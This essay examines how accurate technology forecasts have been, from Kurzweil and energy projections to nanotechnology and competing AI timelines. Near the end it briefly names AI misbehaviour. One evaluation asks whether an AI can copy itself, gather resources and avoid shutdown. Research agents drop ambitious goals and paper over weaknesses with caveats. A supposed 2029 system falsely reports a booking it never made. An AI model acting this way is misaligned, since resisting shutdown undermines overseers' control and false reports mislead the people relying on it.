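The energy forecasts can at least be checked against a number. Many futurist predictions are about how people will live, and whether they are judged correct depends on who scores them. Kurzweil is the best example because he published so many dated predictions, which most forecasters avoid doing.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, written in the late 1990s, Kurzweil described life in 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong asked volunteers to rate the predictions on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers worked for him directly, and a second group took part through a volunteering website. He later repeated the exercise for the 2019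 predictions with 34 assessors.

| Who scored | Year predicted | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 65% |

The remaining predictions were partly correct in Kurzweil's count, and undecidable in the others.

Much of the gap comes from generous readings of vague words. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counts this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and pinned music players to their blouses. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counts this as true because cameras and music players are computers. When he predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye, he meant only that some would exist,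 and the US Army had a few. A reader in 1999 would probably have imagined something else in each case.

Kurzweil is also generous about dates. He marks a prediction "essentially correct" if the technology was only a few years away in 2009, reasoning that the book made its predictions by decade. But a three-year delay is a large error in a forecast made about ten years ahead. It matters more to someone deciding when to invest than to someone who wants to know where technology is going, and Kurzweil says he began forecasting to time his own inventions.

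The scorers also disagreed on what counts as one prediction. Armstrong divided the same chapter into 172 predictions. Two of them, that intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel and that local roads are still mostly conventional, came from one sentence. The first is false and the second trivially true, so splitting the sentence turns one failure into a score of 50%. Counting predictions that depend on each other separately can also distort the score, since a forecaster who makes twenty statements about faster computers will get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong.

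The volunteers may have been too harsh, but bias among them is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 40 percentage points. Commenters on Armstrong's results pointed out that assessors might mark a true prediction as false because they hadn't heard of an obscure product. Kurzweil complains, with some justification, that hostile critics pick out his failures. One critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, and ignored more than a hundred others. Other futurists also rate their own forecasts highly. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist reports that 66% of his forecasts from the 1990s were correct and another 22% were essentially correct.

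Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. He thought even 30% accuracy was much better than chance, though nobody has worked out what chance would be for predictions like these. The 2019 results show how hard such predictions are to judge. The assessors gave their highest accuracy rating to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue, which had little to do with technology. They all rejected his claims about convincing virtual touch and three-dimensional phone calls. Two other predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, were false in 2019 but came true a few months later because of the pandemic. The technology had been ready for years, but he had been wrong about how soon people would want to use it.

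None of these scores compares Kurzweil with a specialist, because nobody asked specialists in 1999 to judge the same statements. One commenter proposed that in future, other people should record whether they agree with each prediction when the forecaster makes it. Predictions that most people thought unlikely would then count for more than obvious ones.

### Which fields and methods have done better?

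Researchers have tried to reduce these distortions by scoring whole collections of forecasts, including forgotten ones. This helps because people mostly remember the extreme forecasts. People still quote an inflated version of the 1974 nuclear forecast but rarely mention the IEA's fairly accurate projections of energy demand.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) had a panel judge each one, and the panel found that fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to the long, steady fall in the cost of electronic components, which gave forecasters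 in 1967 a reliable trend to extrapolate.

*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) later found the same division in military technology. Experts assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Overall accuracy was quite high, but it was significantly higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those that produce physical effects, such as armour or explosives. This is consistent with Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which he now restricts to information technologies. The restriction makes his theory more credible but much narrower, because it excludes new materials and reactors. He believes the law also covers biology, but his forecast of life expectancy casts doubt on that.

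Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared methods as well as fields. Of the nine forecast attributes they tested, only time horizon and method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation were the most accurate, but expert forecasts had the highest proportion of events that eventually happened. They concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are better for predicting when. They also found that predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early, which contradicts the common belief that technology forecasts are usually over-optimistic.

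This is the most useful of the three studies for anyone choosing between a futurist and a specialist, because it suggests asking them different questions. However, its comparison of dates covers only events that have occurred, so it leaves out forecasts that failed completely, such as nuclear-powered cars. Fye and her colleagues also had to interpret many forecasts before scoring them, especially those from government documents. A forecast too vague to score does not count against its author, which rewards vagueness.

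### When has extrapolation worked?

Extrapolation has done best when forecasters extended a trend that had been measured for a long time, such as the cost of solar panels or the price of computing, and predicted nothing beyond it. Each further inference added errors. Cheaper panels led to more solar power than the IEA expected but less than the trend in installations implied, and cheaper chips did not lead to computers in most people's jewellery. Nuclear power had no falling cost to extend, so Farmer and Lafond left it out of their tests, and Goodman and Krymm themselves complained of shifting cost estimates.

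The type of product probably matters too. A solar panel is small, factories make millions of them, and a failed installation costs its owner little, so experience accumulates quickly and no single decision can stop it. A reactor takes years to build, and a regulator, a bank or a lawsuit can stop each one. Brown and Duguid's point about society applies much more strongly to technologies like reactors.

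A trend also lasts only as long as its cause. In the early 1970s several models extended the recent growth of American energy use to 2000, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that all of them drastically overestimated it. Cheap oil had driven that growth, and the oil shocks ended it. The one forecast that came close was made only to show that a future based on renewable energy was possible, not to predict energy use. Likewise, the rise in life expectancy depended on preventing child deaths, which eventually became rare.

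Specialists have been most reliable on large totals that change slowly. The IEA could be right about world energy demand and badly wrong about solar power in the same document, because solar power was too small to affect the total. So an agency's accurate overall record is weak evidence that it will notice a technology that is still small but doubling every two or three years.

These conditions are easier to see afterwards. By 1975 nuclear power had grown rapidly for twenty years, its fuel was far cheaper than oil, and most industrial governments supported it. Solar power supplied almost nothing, and Eklund expected it and similar sources to add only marginally to supply before 1990. He was right about that, and a government would have done well to rely on his judgement for ten years, but would have gone badly wrong by relying on it for forty.

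## Why do institutions keep the two kinds apart?

Extrapolation has done better on some questions and specialist knowledge on others, so a government would benefit from comparing the two. But the two kinds of forecast rarely appear together. Futurists publish mainly in books and magazines, and specialists in journals and official assessments. The penalties for being wrong also differ greatly between the two groups.

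### What does a false alarm cost a specialist?

In February 1992 NASA scientists announced that an ozone hole like the one over Antarctica could open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured greatly raised levels of chlorine monoxide, which helps destroy ozone. But the late winter was warmer than expected, the clouds that host the key reactions did not form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a scientist at another federal agency implied it was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said there would be no more press releases until the agency had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic ozone hole did open in the very cold winter of 2010–11.

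In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues use this episode to support their claim that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Their main evidence comes from studies that compared old projections with later measurements. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank much faster than the models had simulated.

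The IPCC's 2007 report shows how a forecast can omit a known risk without anyone hiding it. Satellites and field teams had found parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models allowed. The IPCC could have published rough estimates from simpler methods, but these were new and had not yet passed peer review. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice and gave a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea-level rise by 2100. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. The report stated the omission openly, and several of its authors told interviewers that it was the best judgement possible at the time. But a planner who copied the range into a flood-defence budget would in effect have assumed that the ice flow would not accelerate.

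Political attacks on climate scientists explain some of this caution. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and her co-authors that scientists' best guesses were often worse than what the assessments contained. However, they found the same habit where no industry or party was applying pressure. In the 1980s many palaeontologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, and one said his colleagues preferred whichever explanation caused "minimum astonishment". Brysse's team traces the habit to what they call a prestige economy, in which a scientist's standing depends on the trust of other scientists, and anything that sounds emotional puts that trust at risk.

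A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a false alarm costs F and a missed danger costs M. Warning people is then worthwhile if the probability of the danger is above

F / (F + M)

In an invented example, missing a danger would harm society twenty times as much as a false alarm, so a warning is worthwhile for society if the danger's probability is above 1/21, or about 5%. But a false alarm would hurt a scientist's reputation five times as much as an omission, so the scientist benefits from warning only if the probability is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the probability is between the two, the scientist is better off staying silent even though society would be better off with a warning.

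The evidence for least drama is thin. It comes from a handful of comparisons that partly share the same data, and the sea-level comparison covers only fourteen years. Temperature projections were about right overall, though those in the IPCC's first report were too high. When a newspaper article later claimed that climate scientists had badly underestimated warming, the climate researcher Alexis Berg replied on the fact-checking site Science Feedback that their projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. The tendency toward least drama seems strongest where the models are weakest, as with ice sheets, and perhaps in committees that have to agree on a text.

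Specialists do not forecast low everywhere. The IAEA badly overestimated nuclear capacity. Part of its job is to promote nuclear energy, so a low forecast would have been more awkward for it than a high one.

### What does a futurist gain from a bold date?

For a futurist, F is close to zero, because few people score old predictions. A book that puts a date on the end of ordinary human life will also attract more readers than one that explains why no date is possible. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider wrote that scientists have a duty to include every doubt, but that getting the public's attention calls for "scary scenarios" and simple, dramatic statements. He hoped that scientists could be both honest and effective. A writer who doesn't face peer review feels only the pressure to get attention.

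Financial interest adds to the separation when the forecaster also sells the technology. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that constant claims by companies building very large AI models that human-level AI is close make the industry's present course look inevitable and necessary. According to Fisher and Severini, people who believe that a transformative technology is coming want to get there first, so the forecast attracts investment that helps it come true.

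Critics have explained gloomy forecasts in the same way. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused some company heads who warn about AI of wanting regulation that would keep out new competitors. Others suspect that talk of extinction makes a product seem more important and distracts from the harm it already does. But warning of extinction would be a strange way to advertise, and company leaders have seen systems that nobody outside has, so their forecasts may contain real information as well as salesmanship. A forecaster's interest in the outcome is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it can't show that the forecast is wrong, especially since critics have found selfish motives for both hopeful and frightening forecasts.

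Specialists also have to sell their work. Some research programmes depend on promises about the future, and the people who run them have to decide which promises to be associated with. Nanotechnology is the clearest example.

### The dispute over molecular nanotechnology

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the molecular assemblers that later alarmed Bill Joy. An assembler would hold reactive molecules in place so that they joined only where its designer wanted. Drexler expected such machines to make almost anything cleanly and precisely, to extend human life enormously and to open up the solar system. He also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves would threaten life on Earth. He set out the physics in a second book, *Nanosystems* (1992).

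The first book inspired scientists including Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. He read it in 1991 and later said it had started his own journey in nanotechnology. He became a leading advocate of a national research effort, and in 2000 the US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), Congress provided about $20.9 billion for nanotechnology research over the following fifteen budget years. By then "nanotechnology" could mean almost any work on very small structures, and Drexler had started calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion.

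In September 2001 Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that molecular assemblers were physically impossible. He reasoned that to control a reaction, a machine would need a finger for every atom involved. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release what they held. Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003. That December *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letter with three more, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

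Drexler first replied that he had never proposed any fingers. He said his machines would position whole molecules without gripping each atom, as enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) do. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they work in water. A machine that depended on them could not make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. He asked what chemistry Drexler would use instead.

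Drexler answered that the machines would contain no enzymes. He described a desktop factory in which computers, conveyors and positioning devices bring molecules together in a dry environment. He said exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the wrong molecules would never meet. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but rarely the one you want. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

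Smalley and Drexler's real scientific disagreement was about the length of that list, and neither could settle it. Smalley's argument about fingers did not apply to what Drexler had proposed. His argument about the list was much better, but it was a chemist's judgement about experiments that hardly anyone had tried, and it did not prove that Drexler's machines were impossible. Drexler had calculations showing that the machines were consistent with known physics, but he could not show how to build the first one. He also complained that Smalley's questions went beyond chemistry into systems engineering. He was right, and this was part of his difficulty, because no single discipline could review the whole factory the way a chemist can review a claim about a reaction.

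Smalley then ended the exchange on a different subject. He had read thirty essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of them were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. Baum confirms that Smalley's objections went beyond science, because he believed talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler had made the same accusation in his first letter, where he argued that false reassurance would eventually cause a worse backlash.

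Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, study this exchange as part of a political process that decided whose research counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for it, which affected funding and legislation. They find that magazines such as *Chemical & Engineering News*, which explain science to a wider audience, helped create the controversy by turning many separate uncertainties into two opposed positions. The format made this likely, because the magazine called the feature a "Point-Counterpoint" and asked whether assemblers were possible, which left little room for a chemist who thought some of the steps would work.

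### Was it right to exclude Drexler?

The nanotechnology industry also distanced itself from Drexler's ideas. The New Atlantis (2004) describes an industry lobbyist who dismissed them as "fantasies", although, in the magazine's view, politicians thought they were paying for those ideas.

Congress asked the National Research Council for an independent review of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves without guidance, as in a snowflake, whereas Drexler wanted machines to put them in place. The reviewers found the question too narrow and added the wider one themselves. Their answer, in *A Matter of Size* (2006), was fairer to both sides than either man had been to the other.

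They concluded that self-assembly already works for materials and simple devices. It fails for very complex objects because it cannot correct mistakes, and the chance of a fatal error grows with the number of parts. They found that the arguments for Drexler's factories used accepted science but described devices that nobody could yet build, which put the work outside the mainstream of both science and engineering. They compared it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket. They wrote that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such factories could be calculated in theory but "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". They recommended funding experiments that would test the key principles and be useful in themselves.

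The comparison with Tsiolkovsky supports both futurists and disciplinary forecasters, because he was right but the first satellite went up 54 years later. The reviewers even made a futurist forecast themselves. They calculated that if the smallest feature chip factories can make kept halving every five years, industry would be patterning single atoms in about forty years. (Eight halvings take the 90 nanometres of 2006 to about a third of a nanometre, roughly the distance between atoms.) They immediately added that many unpredictable things would affect the actual course.

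Since then chemists have made progress with molecular machines, and three of them shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. In 2013 a group in Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a strand, picks up amino acids and joins them in order, somewhat as a ribosome does. But it works in solution and makes one short chain. Joy thought a breakthrough was quite likely within twenty years, a period that ended in 2020, but nobody has built a desktop factory or an assembler that copies itself.

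The programme's managers were right not to bet heavily on Drexler, and the record since then supports them, but they had weaker grounds for treating his idea as impossible. The online essay *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?* distinguishes untested claims from pseudoscience, though it concedes that Drexler's reasoning might contain a hidden flaw. A government can refuse to build a factory and still fund a few cheap experiments to test whether Smalley's list is short. The reviewers saw this in 2006, after five years in which the most prominent argument had been about fingers that Drexler never proposed. Self-protection seems to have affected the tone and certainty of the rejection more than the funding decision.

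### How did AI researchers judge futurist claims about their own field?

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and asked it to address "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, nearly all of them leading AI researchers. It includes none of the futurists whose claims the panel was to examine.

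The panel split into three groups, which looked at the pace and control of AI, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. Members discussed these by email and telephone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. The panel's chairs reported the results in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). The first group had read earlier work on an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel was sceptical of that, of Kurzweil's singularity and of any large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling outsiders that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The chairs also wrote that AI researchers found the field's progress somewhat disappointing.

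The nearer-term warnings have held up well. Panellists worried that criminals and hostile governments would use AI to study individuals and attack computer systems, and that machines would express feelings they did not have. They wanted systems that could explain their own reasoning. Some also asked for research to define an intelligence explosion properly, which would have been a good way to start a serious argument with the futurists. But the interim report gives no date or probability for "unlikely", so it is no easier to score than a vague prediction of Kurzweil's.

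The panel's reassurance held for about five years. Selman recalled in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". A good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds because machines were finally starting to see and hear. This progress came from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons on huge amounts of data. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but it had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman noted that the advance had not been predicted and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks.

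This admission was significant because the futurists had based their forecasts on extrapolating computing power. Selman called the success evidence for the "hardware hypothesis" of Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had long argued that machine intelligence depended mostly on faster computers. The specialists knew much more about AI than the futurists did, but much of their knowledge concerned methods that would soon become less important.

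*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the study it describes, a useful long-running effort to examine AI's effects, back to the panel's work.

The society's second review, AAAI (2025), brought together 24 researchers, seven of them members of the first panel, and surveyed 475 people in the field. Its chapter on ethics and safety explains the earlier silence much as Brysse and her colleagues would. Researchers had promised too much several times, funding had collapsed after each disappointment, and other computer scientists had come to distrust them. Many working on machine learning even avoided the words "artificial intelligence". Researchers learned not to speculate about the future and left that to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. The chapter adds that at least some futuristic ideas are "no longer futuristic". For example, developers can now guide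 an AI system's behaviour with instructions in plain English, which most AI researchers would have laughed at five years earlier.

Newspapers and websites, including Gizmodo, mostly reported a different result, that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. This claim is more specific than the 2009 one but still hard to check. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, for instance, so the 76% is probably not a share of all 475 respondents. The question was also about a method rather than a date, so a respondent could reject scaling and still expect AGI within five years by another route.

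AI has improved very quickly since the survey, partly because developers trained models to reason step by step. Depending on the definition, this training either scales up a current approach or is a new one, and the sceptical majority looks much more accurate if the training counts as new.

### How much does technical expertise help?

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Within two weeks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for international action because "scientists and experts" had declared AI an existential threat. Fisher and Severini object that he treated a divided field as united and credited its members with the wrong kind of authority.

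Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society depends mainly on whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead it is reasonable to predict, and whether technology as a whole accelerates or moves in fits and starts. Knowing exactly how today's language models work does not answer these questions. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning and a signatory, has said that optimists and pessimists differ in temperament, and attributed his own fears to being "mildly depressed". Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 published the first claim that a technological singularity was inevitable, thought the technical route to it could not yet be predicted and was "not important". Fisher and Severini conclude that governments should also count people who study past technological change as experts and give them a say.

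The argument is convincing about the first two questions and less so about the third. Fisher and Severini themselves accept that disputes over scaling, such as whether computing power or other resources will run short, are highly technical. The answers determine much of the trajectory over the next ten years, even if they are little help in forecasting the next hundred. Historians of technology know how often earlier trends broke, but they can't tell whether the next generation of chips will overheat.

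Experts are also good at recognising what an event means once it has happened. When computer vision began to work, an outsider might have noticed only that photo searches had improved. Selman understood that decades of work on planning and reasoning had assumed someone else would supply the vision, and that all of this work had suddenly become more useful. He had not predicted the advance, but within a few years he could explain why it should change people's forecasts.

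## What do fast and slow AI forecasters disagree about?

In April 2025 two small groups published accounts of AI's future that people soon treated as the two ends of the debate. Members of both groups have worked on AI for years and read the same benchmark results, so ignorance of the technology explains little of their disagreement.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave the fast forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies go from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, during 2027. They drew on trend extrapolations, war games, expert comments and experience at OpenAI. Although they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, their median forecasts were later because they also spread substantial probability across the years after it. Their case depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems that do AI research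 produce better AI systems, which then do the research faster.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University gave the slow forecast twelve days later in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish four stages: invention of new methods, innovation (turning methods into products), adoption (people deciding to use the products) and diffusion (organisations and laws changing to suit the technology). Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect transformative effects to take decades. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

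Fast and slow forecasters disagree partly because they forecast different things, as Kurzweil and Acemoglu do. *AI 2027* mainly dates capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor mainly forecast effects. Interest in the slow forecast surged in 2025, when many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that these new supporters might have misunderstood it. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so most AI news, whether of a weak release or a breakthrough, shouldn't change anyone's mind about their forecast. They accept that it will have failed, however, if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well, and faster and cheaper.

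They also have some evidence that capabilities are easier to forecast than effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published a forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded.

### Does AI have to learn from use?

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a company can develop strong AGI in the laboratory. If they disputed only its effects, both forecasts could be right. As their main example, they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can drive in more conditions and so collect better data, but that loop took two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill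 people. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, extends the argument to other work. Much of what an employee needs to know is a trade secret or has never been written down, and new knowledge in medicine or economics often requires experiments on people, which societies will not let AI developers run in whatever numbers they like.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the group behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It argues that the twenty years spent on self-driving cars reflect how much data current AI needs to learn something, and that there is no reason why future AI should need more than people do. The comparison shows that no law of nature requires two decades. But a teenager has already spent sixteen years moving around the physical world, and efficient learning does not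 shorten every wait. A trial that measures deaths over five years takes five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that predicts the result.

The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI will be adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistics. One reason is safety. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) looked accurate in its maker's tests but then missed two thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project replies that these are the most cautious users and that the boldest will determine the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt such tools.

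The figures on each side are compatible. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A person can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while a hospital may need years to reorganise around one. The slow forecast predicts roughly this pattern, but it matters little to the fast forecast. The AI Futures Project says its scenario mainly requires adoption by governments, armed forces and AI companies. The companies matter most because recursive self-improvement would happen inside them. They are also lightly regulated, skilled at using AI and already using their own models, so slow adoption in hospitals is very weak evidence about how fast AI research will go.

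### Can bottlenecks hold back AI research?

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, and that AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. If the rest takes as long as before, the project now takes 10 days, so it is ten times as fast. Making the AI better at the tasks it already does cannot improve on this. The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, then

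overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the law in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They write that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts that AI can do would lead to only a small speed-up overall. The overall speed-up depends on p, the share of the work that AI can do. With a hundredfold speed-up in that share, the whole becomes about twice as fast if AI can do half of the work and about nine times as fast if it can do 90%.

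The reply is that the share of work left for humans shrinks too. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project modelled the share of coding tasks that AI can do as a logistic curve with a ceiling above 100%, so AI eventually does all of them. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, the curve would never reach it, and people would always be better at some important coding task, which the project thinks is unrealistic.

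| Share of the work that becomes instantaneous | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times |

Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the limit on the speed-up tenfold, as much as automating the first 90% does. A modest speed-up today is therefore weak evidence against the fast forecast, since the large gains would come only when almost everything had been automated. But this also means that those gains depend on automating the last few tasks, which may be the hardest.

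Some of what remains may not be work that researchers do. Experiments take time to run on a limited number of chips, and a company cannot remove that wait by adding more AI researchers, although better ones might choose experiments more wisely or stop failing ones sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor expect further bottlenecks that nobody has noticed yet because something else is still holding up progress. Their example is power supply for data centres, whose importance became clear only after companies had begun to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. The fast forecasters also allow for such surprises, but on a different timescale. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives a 25% chance that unknown steps will make the path from automated coding to AI that matches top experts take six months or more.

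Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how much of the work AI can already do. They gave AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The unpublished papers' original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same way.

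The run logs help explain the failures. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. When their own automated reviews found weaknesses, they added caveats and carried on. They finished with more than half of the budget for using AI models unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they had a public position to defend, and they want people who disagree with them on the team for future tests. The AI Futures Project cites a preliminary result that seems to conflict with theirs. On tasks with checkable answers, Anthropic's Opus 5 model matched human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are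 worth running. Both findings could be true if AI has learned to make good research choices only where it can check the outcome. The most important technical disagreement between the camps is probably how far this skill will carry over to open-ended research.

### Why is a middle ground hard to find?

Many people have looked for a position halfway between the two forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think this rarely works, because each forecast assumes a different account of how technology changes society, and combining them can produce contradictions. For example, a forecaster who expects AI to soon automate its own improvement can't also assume that it will spread at the rate electricity did without explaining why far more capable systems would spread no faster. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

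Narayanan and Kapoor find that the two sides often cannot agree on what they disagree about. The *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and considers their lack of a scenario a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview. Their essay compared the exercise to asking people at the start of the Industrial Revolution to predict electricity. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, regards recursive self-improvement as a central point of dispute and was surprised that the essay barely mentioned it. Narayanan and Kapoor gave it little space because they think the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, where a better design cannot remove them.

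This is a good argument against averaging the two stories, but not against dividing one's confidence between them, with perhaps 30% for the fast forecast and 70% for the slow one. Narayanan and Kapoor's account also leaves room for intermediate positions, because they say their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can accept either set without the other. By their account, the journalist Derek Thompson does this. He agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its dangers may appear quickly and justify extraordinary government action. His position is consistent because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology.

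### What happened when opponents compared forecasts in detail?

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which reports an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together and say beforehand what evidence would change their minds. The study brought together 22 people for eight weeks in 2023. The concerned group, made up of experts on AI and its risks, gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 0.12%. The two groups read and discussed each other's arguments, but neither group's forecasts changed much.

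They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do the most to narrow the gap between their forecasts. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

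The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, greatly reduce the population or make people's lives very unhappy. This suggests that much of the dispute was about speed. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the long-range question covered more kinds of harm as well as a longer period.

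### What did the two camps agree on?

Participants in a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, had the same difficulty. They included Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Over two days they looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two camps agreed on, which they revised together and published in *Asterisk* that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

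Both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI automates one part of research, other parts will become bottlenecks, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. Both also agree that if strong AGI arrived within ten years, the consequences would not be normal at all. *AI 2027* thus accepts the bottleneck argument for every stage except strong AGI.

Both camps also thought that AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still fail at ordinary errands in 2029. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient flight to Paris but won't book one to London by accident. Both camps thought an AI system in 2029 might make a mistake that serious and falsely report that it had made the requested booking.

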